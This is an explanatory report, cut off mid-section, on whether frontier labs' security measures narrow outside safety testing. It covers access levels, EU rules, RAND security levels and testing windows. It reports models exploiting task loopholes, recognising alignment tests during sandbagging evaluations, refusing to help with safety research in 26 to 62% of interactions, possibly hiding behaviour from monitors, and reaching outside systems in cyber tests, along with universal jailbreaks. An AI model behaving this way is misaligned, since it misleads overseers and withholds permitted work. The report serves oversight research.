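# Has tighter security at frontier AI labs reduced outside scrutiny of their models?

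## What outside testers need, and four meanings of security

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A few companies develop them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of these companies' leading models are closed, meaning that customers send requests over the internet while the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, stay on servers the developer controls. Anyone who copied the weights could run the model without the developer's permission and remove its safeguards, so developers spend heavily to prevent theft.

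People outside these companies also examine the models, before and after release. They look for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and for bad behaviour, such as deception. This work can require access to what developers most want to protect, so some people fear that tighter security excludes outside testers.

### Who the testers are, and what a test involves

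Governments do some of the testing themselves, mainly through the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Ten governments and blocs, including Kenya, Japan and the European Union, belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formed in November 2024 to develop shared methods. The network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) calls outside evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI.

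Private evaluation organisations do much of the rest. METR measures how long a task a model can complete on its own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend, and Irregular specialises in cybersecurity. Independent researchers mostly work with publicly available models, although OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited them to apply for access to unreleased ones. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, regards outside testing as a complement to internal testing, not a replacement, because company staff know their systems better while outsiders bring independence and specialist knowledge.

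Testing before release usually starts with a contract. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's procedure. Testers sign a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI then gives them secure access to an early checkpoint, a version of the model saved partway through development. If a test requires it, OpenAI also provides a version with fewer safeguards, the model's written reasoning, or selected results from its own tests.

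The testers then choose tasks and set up a harness, the software that gives the model tools and memory and lets it work through many steps. A weak set-up understates what a model can do. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AISI cyber test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (fragments of text) improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Testers also have to check the results. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that some successes came from exploiting loopholes in the tasks.

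Testers give their findings to the developer, which can weigh them in its release decision and often summarises them in a system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model. OpenAI also reviews and approves the testers' own reports before publication. Testers also choose to withhold some information themselves. The UK AI Security Institute cites a Canadian paper in favour of "selective disclosure", under which evaluators leave hazardous datasets and methods of defeating safeguards out of their published results.

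Developers have more bargaining power than outside testers throughout the process. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that access to non-public information typically depends on custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

### Model access, information and time

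The word "access" is too vague for comparing tests. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides it into three parts: what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. More of one part does not make up for a lack of another. A tester who can only send queries will struggle to find some flaws even with the full training data, and a tester with only a few days will not get through a large set of internal results.

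From these parts they build three access levels, each of which includes the one before.

| Level | What testers can do with the model | What the developer tells them |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Query it; compare checkpoints; use a helpful-only version; read the raw chain of thought; switch safety filters on and off | System prompt; tools available to the model; topics included in and excluded from training; brief statements about internal results; details of the safeguards |
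| AL2 (grey-box) | Fine-tune it on their own data; see the probabilities behind each word; change how it selects words; see how the filters respond | How the developer ran its own tests; settings used when the model runs |
| AL3 (white-box) | See and change its internal states; fine-tune it towards objectives of their choosing; examine the filters directly | Full internal test reports and transcripts; detailed breakdown of the training data; filter thresholds; rules on staff access |

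A helpful-only model is a version trained to answer any request, including harmful ones, so that refusals do not hide what it can do. The raw chain of thought is the model's full written reasoning, which ordinary users see only in summary or not at all. Fine-tuning a model means training it further.

AL1 is enough to change how a tester interprets a score. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose by giving it reason to believe that high scores might block its deployment. The model answered correctly, but Apollo could also read its reasoning. OpenAI reports that Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised a test of its alignment in 52% of the samples, compared with none in the comparison condition. If a model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour is weaker evidence that it will behave well elsewhere.

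With AL2, a tester can look for abilities that safety training has suppressed. A model that gives no useful answer about a pathogen may lack the knowledge, or may have been trained not to share it. Fine-tuning on relevant material can reveal the knowledge, which gives a firmer upper limit on what the model could do if misused.

AL3 improves the odds of finding a backdoor, a hidden trigger that sets off behaviour the model otherwise never shows. A tester who can inspect the model's internal states doesn't have to rely on stumbling on the trigger through queries. The evidence for this comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside tester who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

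The levels are a useful but rough measure. Charnock and colleagues worked from public documents, so they may have missed access that developers gave privately. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) borrows the three levels but divides them differently, putting the raw chain of thought and the system prompt in AL2.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

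The nearest thing to an official standard is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025. Developers may sign it as a way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. According to the Commission's page about the Code, the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

Under Appendix 3.4 of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, available in full from the Future of Life Institute, signatories must give those who test a model "adequate access" to it. This includes, "as appropriate", internal states, the raw scores behind each word, chains of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Testers must also receive information such as the system prompt, relevant training data and past test results, as appropriate to the risk and the method. They must have enough time as well, and the Code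 gives at least 20 business days as a suitable example.

Appendix 3.5 extends these terms to independent external evaluators. Signatories must use such evaluators unless the new model is no riskier than one already assessed, or an early search finds no qualified evaluator. To qualify, an evaluator needs relevant expertise, proper information security and a willingness to keep commercial secrets. After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of outside testers free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought, and the equivalent version with the fewest safeguards. The same exemption applies to models no riskier than earlier ones.

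The Code does not specify what access each kind of test requires. Its glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues propose equating AL1 with best practice, AL2 with the state of the art and AL3 with the more innovative category, but they acknowledge that the text could be read differently.

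The Code also defines best practice as what providers of such models accept as best at a given time, so the standard could fall if they all became more cautious together.

When signatories to the Code decide how deep outside evaluators' access should go, they must consider the risk to the model's security and put suitable protections around the test. Their duty to these evaluators does not override the Code's rule on background checks for staff and contractors who might reach unreleased weights. A developer could therefore cite the Code in good faith both to give testers access to a model and to limit that access.

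### Four things called security

Disputes over access often turn on the word "security", which can refer to at least four things.

**Theft protection** keeps people from stealing model weights and trade secrets. OpenAI (2025), for example, described strict access controls around its training environments and its most valuable algorithmic secrets. This is the meaning of security that matters for this report's question.

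**Misuse prevention** stops people from using a model to do harm. Developers filter requests and answers, train models to refuse harmful requests, or release a model only to vetted users. These measures can hinder testers whether or not anyone is trying to steal the weights, because a filter that blocks a criminal's question about a toxin also blocks a researcher's.

**Test containment** keeps a model from affecting anything outside the test. OpenAI reported that Irregular meant to run hacking exercises without internet access, but a configuration error gave the models access. The fix for such a failure is a better-sealed test environment, which may slow testers down without hiding anything from them.

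**National security restrictions** are limits on access or publication that a government requests or orders. Testing on classified subjects is the simplest example. The Frontier Model Forum considers outside help especially valuable for such testing, because developers may lack the data or expertise. Secrecy rules then determine who may see the tasks and results, regardless of what the developer prefers.

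One measure can serve more than one purpose. The Code lists sandboxes, sealed environments for running a model, among its protections against theft because it classifies a model that copies out its own weights as an insider threat. A developer that refuses to hand over a helpful-only version may fear that it will leak or that someone at the testing organisation will use it for an attack. Outsiders can't tell which from the refusal alone, so the reason given for it matters.

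### How theft protection could narrow scrutiny, or widen it

One reason to narrow outside access is that every login is another credential an attacker could steal. Under the Code, signatories must authorise only the people and software that need access to unreleased weights. A security team following that rule will prefer fewer testers.

The weights will also stay on the developer's premises, so testers must work on site or through the developer's interface, using only the functions it offers. Researchers have shown that the probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal details of its size and architecture, so a developer worried about copying has a reason to switch off access to them. Testers then have to estimate the probabilities by repeated sampling. Limits on the rate of output, which the Code lists as a defence against weight extraction, restrict how many samples they can take.

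Outside testers then go through vetting. A large evaluation organisation can pass background checks and document its own security, but a university group of three may not be able to. All of these arrangements take up the time of staff who may already be stretched. If the release date is fixed, each day spent on paperwork and set-up leaves one less day for testing.

The opposite argument is that weak controls make developers refuse access. Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in early 2023, and the full model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. A developer with better tools has options other than handing over a copy or refusing access. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces that let testers study a model's internal states without receiving its weights, accounts that expire automatically, and logs of every file opened. Brundage and colleagues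 suggest showing the most sensitive material on site to a few members of an audit team under a strict non-disclosure agreement, and they point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and penetration testers. OpenAI treats strict security as a condition of deeper access.

This second argument draws on the experience of other industries, which makes wider access plausible at AI companies but doesn't show that it has happened. Good controls make sharing safer, but a developer that has them can still decline, to save staff time or to keep its methods from rivals. Some of the technology is also immature. Secure enclaves, protected hardware on which a tester could run an analysis without seeing the model, still require all parties to be online at once, and Charnock and colleagues expect that such tools will need to become more efficient before they work reliably at scale.

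### What would count as narrowing

In one sense, scrutiny has narrowed if testers get less access than they did before. Where the record is public, readers can check this by comparing the days allowed, the versions supplied and the functions available for one model with those for its predecessor. The comparison shows whether access fell or rose but not why, since a shorter test may result from a rushed launch rather than tighter security.

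In another sense, scrutiny has narrowed if testers get less access than they would have had without the security measures. Suppose a tester had one week of black-box access to a company's model in 2024, and two weeks with the raw chain of thought in 2026. The tester's access has grown, but if the company would also have allowed fine-tuning if it hadn't feared theft, scrutiny has still narrowed in this sense.

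The second kind of narrowing is much harder to demonstrate, because nobody can observe the same company at the same moment with looser security. The contracts are mostly private, and there is no record of the requests testers never made because they expected a refusal. Developers' stated reasons help, but a developer may have several motives at once, and "security" is a more respectable explanation than a tight schedule or a wish to keep information from competitors. Comparing companies doesn't isolate the effect of security either, since those with the strongest protection may also have the most capable models, the most staff and the closest ties to government.

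Some evidence can still help show whether security affects outside testers' access. A developer may name theft as its reason for withholding a particular function, or access may change soon after a specific control is introduced while the release schedule stays the same. A developer may also give one tester, under strict controls, access that it refuses to testers without those controls. This last pattern would suggest that security was shaping access, but it would support the argument that security widens access as much as the argument that security narrows it.

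## How the labs have tightened security since 2023

Controls were already fairly strict in 2023. In its coverage of an interim study of weight security from that year, VentureBeat quoted a statement, apparently OpenAI's, that third parties got the company's most capable models through an API, the interface for sending requests, "so the model weights, source code, and other sensitive information remain controlled". Letting outsiders query a model without giving them a copy predates the measures described below, so those measures cannot have caused it.

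### The RAND security levels

The usual measure of how well a lab protects its model weights comes from a 2024 report that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published at RAND, a US research institute. The report rates protection by the strongest attacker it should stop. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, the researchers identified 38 distinct ways to attack and estimated how feasible each would be for different attackers, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations. They then defined five security levels and proposed preliminary benchmarks for them.

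A developer at SL1 can fend off amateurs. At SL2, it should be able to stop professional hackers who look for easy targets and put moderate effort into each. At SL3, it can withstand cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and at SL4, it can withstand the ordinary operations of leading state hacking units. SL5 is meant to protect a developer that a major state has made a top-priority target.

The labs don't publicly state which security level they have reached, so outsiders have to infer it from the kinds of attacker each company claims to resist. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights from the research organisation FAR.AI, pointed out this lack of disclosure before giving a personal estimate.

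RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) adapted the framework to the methods and know-how that make AI systems better, with 44 attack routes and five levels of its own. Weights are files that a developer can lock in one place, but a single conversation or a glance at a screen may give away a training method. A company can let outside testers query a model without exposing the weights, but it can't explain in detail how it trained the model without revealing some of its know-how.

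### Anthropic's ASL-3 measures of May 2025

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties protections to a model's abilities. Until May 2025 it released all its models under a standard called ASL-2 (AI Safety Level 2), which included defences against opportunistic theft. With Claude Opus 4 it moved to ASL-3, which it described as suitable for defending against sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic adopted the stricter standard as a precaution, as it had not established that Opus 4 needed it.

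Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 new controls. One, which the company considers unusual, limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. A leading model's weights are so large that this limit protects them even from an intruder who has broken through everything else. If the weights filled one terabyte and the limit were 10 gigabytes a day, for example, copying them out would take 100 days, and the unusual traffic could expose the thief long before then. Anthropic called the 2025 limits preliminary and expected to lower them over time.

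A limit on outbound data should not hinder a tester who only exchanges text with the model, because text takes up little data, but it could obstruct one who wants to export large recordings of the model's internal states.

The second main control requires two people to approve any access to the weights. An employee who needs them must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a colleague's authorisation, which expires automatically. An attacker who takes over one account cannot access the weights without the second person's approval. Anthropic publicly discussed two-person approval as early as July 2023.

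Company devices run only approved programs, which blocks much ordinary malware. Some changes to code that handles model weights or security need extra reviews, and programmers must sign their changes cryptographically so that nobody can submit one under another person's name.

Anthropic designed its ASL-3 security standard to resist organised criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or state hackers who target the company specifically. By that description, ASL-3 is close to SL3 on RAND's scale, although weaker against insiders. About 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles at the time, near the bottom of the 5% to 10% range that Anthropic had anticipated in the standard.

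The security half of the document sets no limits on outsiders who test the model. The outside experts it covers are mostly auditors and penetration testers, who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses. Partners who host the models must apply equivalent protections. The half on misuse is more relevant to model testers because it allows vetted organisations to apply for exemptions from some filters on Claude's answers. According to a note there, safeguards may be impossible to maintain if untrusted users can fine-tune a model without moderation, which is a reason to restrict fine-tuning because of misuse rather than theft.

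### Anthropic's hardening in 2026

By early 2026, Anthropic had become more cautious about what it could promise on security. AINews reported that an earlier version of the company's policy had conceded that one company might not be able to defend against state-level attackers alone. In the February 2026 assessment in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic kept ASL-3 protections for its most powerful models but declined to guarantee a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

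A larger push began in early April. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the security team thought the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its staff were running autonomous AI agents on a scale that older access controls could not handle. Anthropic redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Some researchers also moved temporarily from model training to safeguards and security. By early summer, most teams had met the company's conditions for returning to their usual work.

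Anthropic now set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, whereas the 2025 controls had slowed outbound data. It also reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data. It required internal services to verify each other's identity before exchanging anything.

Anthropic published this account on 31 August, after Claude models had reached real computer systems during outside cyber tests, so the post also describes a pause in such tests and new practices for the organisations that run them. Anthropic attributed those steps to test containment and said its internal security had not contributed to the incidents it reported on 30 July. The April programme was already under way, and Anthropic lists no restrictions on outside testers among its results.

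The most demanding plan involves isolated networks, which have no outside connection. Anthropic suggested in 2025 that model weights might eventually have to move onto such networks, but in May 2026 it doubted that this would be feasible within one or two years. By 19 October it had built prototype environments and run work in them to measure the loss of productivity. It planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future" but had put off the matching physical security. A broader hardening programme has a target date of 1 July 2027.

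Isolation would affect outside testers more directly than the earlier controls. Testers who connect over the internet could not reach a model on a sealed network unless the developer built a route in or invited them on site. The roadmap does not connect isolation with outside testing, but its policy goals include a proposal, due on 15 December 2026, on how governments can support deeper access for independent evaluators.

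Security concerns have also led Anthropic to publish less about its own protections. The company removes material from the public version of its roadmap to protect intellectual property and to avoid helping attackers. Full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, receive the complete version.

### The training delay of November 2026

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model. Amodei said the main purposes were to protect the weights better and to improve alignment (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He wrote that no security or safety incident had prompted the decision.

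*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from training and inference teams to projects that include alignment. The models already on sale stayed available.

Amodei doesn't name any specific control in the passage, so the delay is good evidence of Anthropic's priorities but not of what changed. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have used its computers for the next stage of training anyway, which can't be determined from the announcement alone.

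Anthropic's major security effort overlapped with a plan for deeper outside scrutiny. In September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to giving embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company, ongoing access similar to an employee's. By the time of the delay, the company had begun working with them, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

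### OpenAI's compartments and the controls for Astra

Much of what the public knows about how OpenAI tightened security in 2025 comes from a July *Financial Times* report based on unnamed people close to the company. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) summarizes that report, which described stricter controls on sensitive information and closer vetting of staff. The changes reportedly accelerated after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers.

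Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* gives more detail from the same report. OpenAI staff could discuss a project only with colleagues cleared for it. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the newspaper. The company later refined the system. Some offices required a fingerprint scan. OpenAI kept its most sensitive technology on computers that never went online, and its systems could not connect to outside networks without explicit approval.

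These measures only partly address the fear of distillation. Offline computers and fingerprint scanners protect weights and research secrets from intruders and disloyal staff, but they do nothing to stop distillation, because it uses a model's answers, which any customer can collect. According to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*, OpenAI denied that it was responding to a specific breach and described the changes as part of a heavy investment in security and privacy.

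The reported restrictions apply to employees, but they could affect testers indirectly, because an employee without clearance for a project can't answer a tester's questions about it. The press accounts contain no example of this.

A year later, OpenAI explicitly linked security to outside testing. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, concerned an unreleased model called Astra. The night before publication, the company had concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, the higher of two thresholds in its safety policy. A model reaches that threshold if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

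In response, OpenAI began strengthening the encryption and protection of the weights, restricting the model's network access and tools, and running it in isolated environments. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. Automated monitors would check the model's reasoning and could trigger an intervention if they detected signs of dangerous activity. OpenAI announced these controls as one package, although some protect against theft and others contain the model itself.

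In the post, OpenAI committed to having "relevant government agencies and select AI safety organizations" test Astra, and to recommending security controls for its outside testing partners to use in riskier tests. The new controls came with a plan for outside testing from the start. The word "select" leaves open how many organisations would take part.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale more openly. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends a RAND-based security level for each of several dangerous capabilities, with the highest levels for models that could automate AI research. These recommendations are for the whole field, so they do not show which level Google has reached.

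Google also supported the study of secure access by Hurel and colleagues, though the views are the researchers' own. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some of them from frontier labs, and described a field in which "developers restrict access out of security concerns". This directly supports the idea that security limits scrutiny, but it is a general observation, not tied to a date or a specific control. Their seven categories of risk show what might worry a security team about testers, including outright theft, reconstruction of a model's capabilities, stolen login details and access that persists.

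Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, limits access to a model it judges high-risk to a core research team and calls for protection against hacking and theft. In August 2025 xAI claimed in its risk management framework that its security could stop a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing critical information about its models. That would be around SL2 or SL3 on RAND's scale, depending on how well organised an attacker xAI had in mind. Meta also disclosed a security incident in August 2026, in which a model under development hacked an outside system. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of US Representative Ted Lieu, attributes the incident to a testing company's configuration error, which makes it a failure of test containment rather than evidence of how well Meta guards its weights.

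### Which claims outsiders have checked

Anthropic has the most documented outside checks of the security measures described here. Auditors examined the company for several certifications, including ISO 27001, a general standard for managing information security. Outside experts also reviewed the early design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested improvements. Anthropic has not published their reports, so readers cannot tell how serious any weaknesses they found were. A security management certificate is also weaker evidence than a test of whether a particular kind of attacker could steal the weights.

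Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also places weight security among the measures that block dangerous actions by models inside the company. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but had not done so. METR, an outside organisation, did review part of the February edition. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on non-public material and concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. The review covered the automation of research, so it is not evidence for or against the claims about theft protection. It does show that an outsider with confidential information can publish a critical verdict.

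The evidence for OpenAI's 2025 security measures comes from anonymous sources. OpenAI published its Astra post the day after the decision it describes, and the post presents several controls as still in progress, so it is better evidence of what the company planned than of what it completed.

### The steps by date

The table lists the main dated steps at Anthropic and OpenAI, for comparison with changes in testers' access.

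| Date | Developer | Security step | What the account includes about outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | First Responsible Scaling Policy, tying protections to model capabilities | Not compared here |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | ASL-3: limits on outbound data, two-person approval for weight access, approved software only | No limits in the security measures; exemptions from misuse filters for vetted organisations |
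| Reported July 2025 | OpenAI | Compartments, staff vetting, fingerprint access, offline computers | Press accounts describe restrictions on staff |
| April to early summer 2026 | Anthropic | Outbound traffic blocked by default, fewer accounts with standing access, engineers moved to security | No limits among the listed results; separate containment rules for cyber testers followed in August |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI | Stronger weight protection and isolation for Astra; some internal work paused | Testing by government agencies and selected organisations; recommended security controls for testers |
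| 19 October 2026 | Anthropic | Prototype isolated environments completed; wider use planned | No link to isolation; separate proposal on deeper evaluator access due in December |
| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic | Announcement of a pretraining delay of at least six weeks, partly to improve weight security | Work with embedded evaluators already under way |

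## How much time outside testers get before release

Developers and testers sometimes publish test dates, so testing time is easier to compare than most other parts of outside access. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects many of these dates from system cards and testers' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so some entries may be wrong. The entries for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.6 match the original documents.

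### The 20-business-day standards

The EU Code of Practice describes a testing period of "at least 20 business days" as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". AEF-1, a 2025 standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, advises that "at least 20 business days are often necessary" to complete the stages of an evaluation "when assessing substantially novel systems".

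Neither the Code nor AEF-1 sets an absolute minimum. The Code's figure applies to "most" risks and methods, and AEF-1's figure "often" applies to new kinds of system. Charnock and colleagues write in one place that the Code requires 20 business days and in another that it describes that period as appropriate. The second description is closer to the Code's text.

AEF-1's limit to novel systems matters because several of the models tested were updates, and a short test of a modest update is less worrying than one of a new flagship. METR called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a "low-risk incremental improvement" on GPT-5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that model fell below the "notably more capable" threshold at which company policy requires a comprehensive assessment.

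### The published windows

The dates in the table come mainly from miclchen's list. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers the latest model in the comparison. The Future of Life Institute, which compares companies' safety practices, asked some developers to report the longest period of continuous access that any outside evaluator had. One tester, SecureBio, specialises in biological risks. Red teams attack a system to find its weaknesses.

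The business-day figures include every weekday from the start of a testing window to its end, except the day of release. They don't subtract public holidays, and they count a week as five days when only the window's length, not its dates, is public. Most are therefore upper limits on the time available.

| Model and release | Outside tester | Published window | Business days | At least 20? | Source |
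|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (February 2024) | Several groups | "A number of weeks" | Unknown | Unclear | miclchen |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Red teams | About 2.5 months before launch, for the whole programme | About 50 | Unclear for any one tester | miclchen |
| o1-mini (September 2024) | METR | 28 August to 9 September | 9 | No | miclchen |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 3 to 9 September | 5 | No | miclchen |
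| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | Most work done in one week | 5 | No | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days | 5 | No | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | 10 to 15 | No | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | Outside evaluators | One week | 5 | No | Charnock and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Unnamed | More than three weeks, at most five | 16 to 25 | Unclear | Future of Life Institute |
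| Grok 4 (2025) | Unnamed | More than five weeks | More than 25 | Yes | Future of Life Institute |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | First access four weeks before release; three weeks of testing | 20 of access, 15 of testing | Borderline | miclchen |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Prompt-injection red team | Two weeks | 10 | No | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI | From 22 September; launch on 29 September | 5 | No | miclchen |
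| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 4 to 14 November | 9 | No | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days from 13 November | 6 | No | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | CAISI | One week | 5 | No | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Apollo Research | From 24 January; launch on 5 February | At most 8 | No | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 | No | Anthropic |
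| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | CAISI | One week | 5 | No | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 | No | miclchen |
| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | Four private red teams | More than a month from 3 June | At least 23 | Yes | OpenAI |

Of the 21 testing windows, 15 were shorter than 20 business days, and 14 of those lasted ten days or less. The other was METR's test of o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI reported as 15 days and METR as three weeks. The two figures agree if OpenAI was counting working days.

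Only the testing periods for Grok 4 and GPT-5.6 clearly exceed the standard, with caveats for both. xAI reported the length of Grok 4's testing period in a survey without naming the testers, so outsiders can't check it. The four red teams for GPT-5.6 spent their time looking for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that defeat the safeguards across many harmful requests, rather than measuring everything the model could do.

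OpenAI also continued testing GPT-5.6 after the first customers had it, during a limited preview for trusted partners that the US government had requested. METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, on 26 June. If the preview began that day, the red teams had 17 business days before any customer used the model and at least 23 before general release.

GPT-5 is the borderline case, because it meets the standard only if every business day between METR's first access and the release counts. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August, exactly 20 business days later. But METR tested the model for only three weeks, or 15 business days, and shared preliminary results on 1 August. It is unclear whether its access continued until the release. The Future of Life Institute puts the longest continuous access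 to GPT-5 at more than two weeks and at most three.

The early OpenAI entries are hard to use because OpenAI did not disclose how long each tester had access. Red-teaming of GPT-4o ran from early March to late June 2024, well past the May launch. For GPT-4, released in March 2023, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before launch.

### Calendar access and working time

A tester with access for two weeks doesn't necessarily have two weeks to test the finished model. METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives an unusually detailed example:

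- **4 November 2025:** METR received an early checkpoint.
- **5 November:** It gained access to a version with visible reasoning and sent OpenAI a list of questions about the model and the company.
- **7 November:** It received a second checkpoint.
- **10 November:** OpenAI answered the most critical questions.
- **11 November:** METR learned that the second checkpoint was the final one.
- **12 November:** METR learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally repeat its tests.
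- **14 November:** METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report for review.

METR describes this as a two-week evaluation, but all the results in the published report date from after the bug notice, except those clearly labelled as coming from the early checkpoint. The period from that notice to the preliminary report was three business days, counting both dates. METR's *Evaluation reports* page dates the final version to 19 November, so METR had at most a week to collect most of the results it published.

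The earlier days were still useful because METR could study the first checkpoint's failures and learn whether they came from the model or from broken tasks. It then knew which tasks to treat with caution when the later version arrived. But repeating a test takes time that the tester had set aside for something else.

CAISI's one-week window for Claude Opus 4.5 included "at least 2–3 days of red-teaming", so the active attack work may have filled only half of it. Some work also continues after release. METR did most of its testing of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a single week and published its report on 4 April 2025, although Anthropic had released the model in February. Extra time for analysis improves a report, but findings that arrive after release can't affect the decision to release the model.

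The number of days also doesn't measure how many people did the work or how fast they could run it. Microsoft's red team had more than 70 experts examine GPT-5 over several weeks. The team was not independent, because Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, but a small evaluation organisation could not do as much work in the same time. Google gave outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro higher usage limits than its customers had, though it still capped the testers' requests or daily use. A tester who reaches a cap needs more days to finish the same tasks.

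### What testers can learn in a week

Charnock and colleagues expect tests of one to three weeks to find mainly obvious weaknesses. In that time, testers can run public benchmarks, try known attacks and roughly estimate what the model can do. They usually don't have time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build the software a particular model needs or repeat failed runs.

A short test works best when the tester has prepared the tasks in advance. UK AISI spent three working days testing Claude Opus 4.6 with an existing set of tasks to see whether the model would sabotage AI safety research. It found no sabotage. It could also compare the model with two earlier Claude models. Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, compared with 62% for Sonnet 4.5 and 60% for Opus 4.5.

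UK AISI cautioned that the result came from a limited number of scenarios, and that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely or only when confident that nobody would catch it. More time would have let the institute try more scenarios, though even a long test can miss very rare behaviour.

Finding a weakness in a safeguard can take much less time than ruling one out, since a week of failed attacks gives only modest assurance that the safeguard will hold. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of pre-launch testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones the institute reported, but the institute expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

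Giving testers more time also has drawbacks. Developers must assign staff to supervise the test and may have to delay the release. The model may also change so much during 20 business days that the results no longer apply to the version customers receive. Giving testers the finished model avoids this problem but delays the launch by the full testing period.

More time wouldn't solve every problem. METR estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete tasks about 11 hours long if cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours long if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust. It listed the access OpenAI had provided but not how long the access lasted, so readers can't judge whether a longer test would have narrowed the range. METR also warned that future models might learn to hide bad behaviour from OpenAI's monitoring. It argued that checking for this requires deep access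 to internal systems, which the usual test before release doesn't provide.

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

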